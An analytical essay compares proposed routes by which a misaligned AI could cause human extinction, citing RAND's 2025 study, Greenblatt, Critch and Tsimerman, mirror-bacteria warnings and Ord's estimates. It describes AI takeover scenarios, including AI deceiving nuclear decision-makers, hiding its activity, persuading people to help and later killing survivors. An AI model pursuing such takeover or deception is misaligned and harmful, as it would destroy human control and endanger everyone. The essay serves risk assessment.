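The reply is strong if the AI has uncontested control and can maintain itself. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain "takes a risk of destroying itself". The replicators would therefore have to make chips and power stations as well as poison.

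The reply also means that the poison would only have to give the AI control, because the later destruction of the habitat would cause the extinction. The attack would no longer have to reach the last submarine crew, but the AI would have to want to kill the survivors, or at least not care enough to avoid killing them.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that this is overwhelmingly likely. He agrees that an AI with effectively all power and no reason to spare people would end up killing everyone. But he thinks keeping people alive would delay its expansion by less than a year, and probably less than a month. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare people.

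Greenblatt estimates that, if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction. He gives 15 percent to extinction through industrial expansion and smaller amounts to AIs that actively want people dead and to the takeover itself. When extinction does not happen, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. Altogether, about half of humanity dies in expectation:

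0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He guessed there was about an 85 percent chance that an AI would care even slightly about human survival. A commenter who shared much of his reasoning put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. No experiment on present systems could settle this disagreement, because it concerns what a future AI would value once nobody could stop it.

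In a 2026 reply in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that partial extermination is unlikely. He reasons that people would fight back if they saw their world becoming uninhabitable, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also limit a disaster until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everyone on board.

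The comparison shows that deaths can cluster at the extremes. But an aircraft's passengers are all in one place and go through the same crash, whereas extinction is difficult to cause because people are in so many different places.

Levin, who also presents his numbers as highly speculative, gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The other 29 percent covers both extinction and the AI keeping a tiny remnant of humanity under its total control, so he doesn't give a separate probability for extinction.

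## 2025 to 2026: comparison with other proposed routes to extinction

Most arguments that AI could wipe out humanity don't depend on nanotechnology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual scenarios into two groups. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, and the main worry is biological and chemical weapons. In the second, the AI adopts goals that conflict with human interests, and people can't regain control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) made much the same division after researchers at Anthropic warned in September that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

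Misuse requires only an AI that helps a malicious person, but loss-of-control scenarios, including the hidden poisoning, usually assume a system at least as capable as humans at a wide range of tasks. The weaknesses in the poisoning scenario would be very reassuring if poisoning were the easiest way for such a system to kill everyone, but they matter much less if a simpler method would work.

Every route has to meet the same conditions. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

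### RAND's search for a convincing scenario

RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, made the most direct attempt to test specific routes to extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. He described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

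They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success. Vermeer describes the study as an analysis with no players or simulated battles, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls it a war game.

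The team chose three threats commonly seen as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each, they worked out what it would take to kill everyone and what the AI would have to do. One convincing scenario would refute their hypothesis, but failing to find one among three cases would not prove it. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, since a scenario can be a serious danger without being certain.

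**Nuclear war.** Vermeer's team considered three ways an AI might become involved: a government could give it a role in nuclear decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

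**Pathogens.** The team was less certain about this route. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and says it is probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. The report is more guarded. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the team says it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". The team also thought that the infrastructure an AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

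Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The report concludes that deliberately heating the planet with enough of them could make all of it uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change, even if an AI made it worse, would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about. Somebody would have to produce the gases on a huge scale for a long time without anyone stopping it.

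The case that depended least on advanced technology therefore came closest to refuting the hypothesis. It also avoids the problem of the last survivors, because a planet too hot to live on affects people everywhere, including remote places.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need in all three cases:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
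3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to, but causing extinction would still be "immensely challenging". None of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

The report also considers combinations of methods. One method might make up for another's weakness, and a small population that survived an attack would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This qualification is sensible because studying methods separately can miss their combined effects. However, combining two methods does not help them reach an isolated island that neither can reach alone.

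### Applying RAND's method to nanotechnology

RAND did not examine nanotechnology, which Vermeer mentions only as something other people expect a superintelligence to use. The same method would be hard to apply to it. The team could be fairly confident about nuclear war because the number of warheads is known, and about heating because physicists can calculate how much heat a gas traps, but nobody can list what a replicator could do in the same way, and Freitas's heat limit hardly constrains a poisoning.

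The method would probably lead to the same conclusion about the hidden poisoning as about pathogens, which is that nobody can show it would cause extinction or rule that out. But the evidence for the poisoning is much weaker. Some pathogens have already spread around the world, whereas there are no replicators to study and no laboratory has the equipment to make one.

The scenario assumes one of RAND's four requirements, that the AI has the objective of causing extinction. Another, control of the necessary physical systems, is harder to meet than in the nuclear or heating cases, because the systems don't exist yet and the AI would first have to get somebody to build them. The AI would also have to hide for longer, since it would have to keep both the development and the spread secret.

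Nanotechnology does better on the fourth requirement in theory, but only if the machines can both poison people and do their work. Unlike bombs and most germs, replicators might also persist. An epidemic tends to fade when it runs out of people to infect, but a machine that ran on sunlight could still be there when a submarine crew came ashore. The crew would know that something had killed everyone else, but whether they could find the machines and protect themselves would depend on details that nobody can specify.

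### Mirror life

Mirror life is probably the closest thing to a dangerous replicator in current science. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The immune system recognises many germs by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to recognise a mirror-image germ. The organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to recognise it too. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong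 new evidence shows that they would be safe.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade and a large investment. But there is good reason to think one could exist, because its chemistry would be practically the same as that of an ordinary cell, which provides a working design. Diamondoid replicators have no such model. An AI that wanted a dangerous self-copying organism would have far fewer scientific problems to solve if it started from a cell rather than Drexler's machines, though building a whole mirror cell would still be extremely difficult.

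Mirror bacteria also fit the extinction scenario less well than Yudkowsky's replicators do. They could not wait for a set time, so people would start falling ill while there was still time to investigate. Infecting a substantial fraction of species would also not necessarily kill every human. But the damage would extend beyond those infected, because people need crops and animals. The bacteria might also grow poorly outdoors, where many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but the scientists did not consider this a reliable safeguard.

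The comparison with mirror life weakens one argument for the nanotechnology scenario. The scenario's advocates stress that machines could be stronger and faster than anything alive, but even a slow, fragile mirror organism could be a serious danger if the body did not recognise it.

### A taxonomy based on intent

RAND concluded that extinction requires somebody to intend it, and this holds for the three cases it studied. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives an example in which nobody intends extinction.

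They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They call it unintentional if no intention to kill lay behind it, and otherwise classify it by whether a state, an institution, individuals or an AI had the intention. They put an event that fits more than one category in the first one that applies. An intention to kill only some people still counts if nearly everyone dies as a result.

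Critch and Tsimerman define their categories to cover every possible case, so the fact that they do doesn't show that any case is likely. They illustrate each category with a story and present these stories as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts.

In the unintentional story, robots become common assistants from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main consumers. Humans become a poor minority with little political power. Covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines is more profitable than growing food, and pollution that harms only people no longer matters to the economy. Some people rebel and lose. Most of those who remain starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

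In the story about an AI's own intentions, two AI systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A war kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly under the systems' rule while the systems build an economy that does not need people. Once this economy is complete, the systems begin using the living world, including humans, as raw material.

The hidden poisoning would belong in this last category, but the story reaches the same result without any new kind of molecular machine. It requires robots that can run an economy, which is a demanding but more familiar assumption. It does not require a secret attack on everyone at once, because people lose control before the AI has any reason to kill the last of them.

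Several of the stories do not end in extinction. The war between states kills "almost all humans". In the story about institutions, a robotics company releases pathogens after preparing a vaccine for its own staff, and most other people die. These are reasonable examples of omnicide as the taxonomy defines it, but each would need another step to result in extinction.

### Losing control gradually

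The unintentional story overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI systems take over more of the work. In a response published in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote a 2025 paper on the subject expects AI to surpass human intelligence "across the board" in roughly five years if nothing changes. The researcher thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could follow, quickly or gradually, and may be more likely than not.

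Gradual disempowerment avoids most of the difficulties of a secret attack. People hand over power willingly because each step is useful, so the AI does not have to hide anything. The danger would be much easier to notice than a microscopic machine, but agreeing to stop would be hard, since any company or country that gave up the most capable systems might fall behind its rivals.

But people can lose power without dying. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to change the arrangement or withdraw from it.

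Gradual disempowerment therefore explains how people might become unable to defend themselves, but not why they would die. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machine economy takes over the land that grows food. This could kill everyone if it continued until no farmland was left, but the systems running the economy would have to value the last farms less than whatever replaced them. Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources applies here too.

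### The routes side by side

The table compares the routes on the same questions. The entries are judgements based on the published findings, and several of them are uncertain.

| Route | Does the technology exist? | Does it need new science? | Does it spread by itself? | Could people detect it and respond? | Would anyone survive? | Does the AI need human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | No | No | Detection is easy, but there is little time | Almost certainly | Yes, or access to weapons systems |
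| Engineered pandemic | In part | Probably | Yes | Yes, once people fall ill | Probably, in isolated groups | Yes, unless it has capable robots |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes, but defences are uncertain | Unknown | Yes, to create them |
| Deliberate heating | Yes | No | The gases mix through the air | Yes, with years to act | Perhaps not, if it ran its course | Yes, unless it controls industry |
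| Environmental destruction as a side effect | No, it needs self-sustaining automated industry | Mainly better AI and robots | Yes, as industry grows | Easy to see, perhaps impossible to stop | Not if it went far enough | Not by that stage |
| Gradual loss of control | In part | Better AI and robots | Yes, as people adopt AI | Easy to see, hard to agree on | Yes, unless something else kills them | Yes, and people would give it freely |
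| Replicators with a hidden poison | No | Yes, a great deal | In theory | Unknown | Probably a few | Yes, at least for the first machines |

No route does well on every question. Nuclear weapons exist but can't kill everyone. The routes most likely to leave no survivors would take a long time and happen in the open, so they would succeed only if people couldn't or wouldn't stop them. Replicators are supposed to combine thorough destruction with secrecy, but they need more new science than any other route.

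The table also suggests that the choice of weapon matters less than whether a method has to reach people or removes the conditions everyone needs to live. Bombs, germs and hidden poisons have to reach people, so the arithmetic about the last survivors applies to them in full. Extreme heating and the destruction of the environment do not, and although people in sealed shelters might survive for a while, isolation would no longer protect them indefinitely. Mirror bacteria could work partly in both ways. Destroying the environment would suit an AI that had already won, as in Bostrom's account, while a hidden poisoning would mainly help it to win.

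### Asking for evidence at every step

In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki ask how a failure could grow into a permanent disaster and what might stop it, rather than which weapon an AI might use. They look at dependence on shared infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, political instability and the concentration of power. Their list of broad pathways doesn't include nanotechnology, though they don't claim the list is complete.

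Many systems can fail together in at least two ways. Several services may share a weakness, such as a fault in an AI model they all use, or one service's failure may cause another to fail, as when a power cut stops communications. The difference affects how to prevent the damage. Backup systems help with a shared weakness only if they don't have it too.

They describe a series of barriers to extinction by an AI that pursues the wrong goals: testing, limits on what the system can reach, decisions about whether to deploy it, efforts to stop it, and people's ability to survive and recover. An argument for extinction has to explain why each barrier that matters would fail. They warn against treating the barriers as independent, a common error in optimistic calculations, because the same mistaken assumption can defeat several of them. Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail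 only once in 100,000 attempts if they were independent, but could all fail nearly one time in ten if they depended on the same faulty test.

Sienicki and Sienicki also extend their formula for extinction, P(F) × (1 − Q), to cover slow routes. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is a permanent outcome such as extinction and Q is now the chance of avoiding E after C, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

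Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a sudden catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of avoiding extinction after one is 99 percent. The chance of extinction from a sudden catastrophe is then 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that people die out slowly without one, the total is 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from slow decline. Showing that a sudden attack would leave survivors lowers only the first estimate, and RAND's study of nuclear war and pathogens is mainly about that kind of risk.

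No experiment can measure the chance of extinction directly, so the paper recommends studying smaller questions, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond. To test the poisoning scenario in a similar way, researchers could add a harmless, unfamiliar particle to some routine medical or environmental samples and record how many laboratories noticed it. This would provide data on detection, which is now a matter of guesswork, but would not settle whether replicators are possible.

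The paper also distinguishes between observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and permanent outcomes. In nanotechnology, placing carbon atoms on silicon is an observed mechanism. A free-living replicator is a long extrapolation from that result, and a poisoning that kills everyone is an even longer one. The pandemic route starts from much firmer evidence, because germs are known to spread around the world. For both routes, explanations of how the last survivors would die are speculative.

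### Ord's estimates and later ones

The best-known attempt to put numbers on different existential risks comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His definition includes extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a permanent loss of its potential in other ways. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about extinction alone, in a tournament that produced the estimates for AI in the previous section. Their median answers make a useful comparison:

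| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 percent | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percent | 0.55 percent | 0.074 percent |
| All causes | about 17 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |

All three put AI first but disagree about the other risks. The median expert's probability of extinction from nuclear war was more than five times Ord's probability of existential catastrophe from it, even though existential catastrophe also includes outcomes short of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction, while RAND found the opposite.

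None of these estimates gives a separate figure for nanotechnology used by an AI. Ord's 10 percent includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control, so it isn't the probability that an AI kills everyone. He thought his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He also put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 3 percent, the same as for engineered pandemics.

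Ord made his estimates before the release of ChatGPT and the recent advances in AI, so they are best treated as one writer's view in 2020. When he reviewed the subject in 2024, he thought the danger from climate change had gone down and the danger from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. RAND also published an assessment of six global threats in 2024. According to a newsletter preserved by the Archive of Political Emails, the researchers thought global catastrophic risk had been increasing overall and would probably continue to increase over the next decade.

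Vermeer doubts that such forecasts do much to help policymakers or reduce risk. They do show how informed people weigh the routes against each other.

### Should weak routes lower concern?

One response is that concern should fall as specific routes turn out to be difficult. People have spent decades looking for ways technology could end the human species. If careful researchers examine the most frightening candidates and keep finding that some people would survive, that is evidence that extinction is hard to cause. A superintelligence would still be limited by the physical tools it had to work with.

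The Existential Risk Observatory rejected this reasoning in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), saying that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It compared the study to looking inside the mind of something vastly smarter than the researchers and predicting what that mind would do. This is close to the lower-bound argument, but the Observatory named no method that would supply the lower bound.

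The Observatory's stronger objection was that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

A reader replied that this changed the subject, because losing control does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. The reader suggested that critics who thought RAND's list was too short should begin by describing a method that would work. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others or to make weapons under a false pretext, and that an AI would be in no hurry.

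The Observatory is right that the order of events matters, and RAND's method gives little weight to it because it mainly assesses what each threat could do by itself. But the Observatory's argument depends on the takeover, which needs its own evidence. The Dutch example shows that a country may surrender after losing a tiny fraction of its people to an army that is already winning, but not how an AI without an army would reach that position. Other countries also kept fighting and ended the occupation five years later, and a global takeover would have to leave nobody able to do the same.

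The appeal to unknown methods is harder to assess. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs less than seven years later. A list of possible weapons written in 1930 would probably have left them out or treated them as fantasy, which is good evidence that such lists are incomplete. But nuclear weapons were an enormous scientific surprise and, according to RAND's analysis, still can't kill everyone.

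An unknown method would have to meet the same conditions as the known ones. It would have to reach people in every kind of environment, or make all those environments uninhabitable, and do so before people could stop it. A misaligned AI might find a better way to meet these conditions, but it would still have to meet them. The possibility of an unlisted route is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as an upper limit on the danger, but it does not mean that some route must be easy.

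How much the failure of one route should lower concern about the others also depends on why it failed. The shortage of nuclear warheads is almost irrelevant to the threat from replicators. The difficulty of reaching isolated people counts against any attack that requires finding the victims. Doubts about whether an AI could act without human help count against nearly every route, but they will weaken if robots become able to run factories and power stations.

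The dispute also affects what people think should be done. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, because people would lose the benefits of AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms from AI first. The Existential Risk Observatory considers a "wait and see" approach irresponsible, partly because RAND's own report takes seriously the danger of AI-enabled nuclear and biological attacks, even where it doubts they would cause extinction.

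Some precautions make sense on either view. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Better surveillance might also help against the hidden poisoning, if laboratories that look for unfamiliar germs also report unfamiliar particles.
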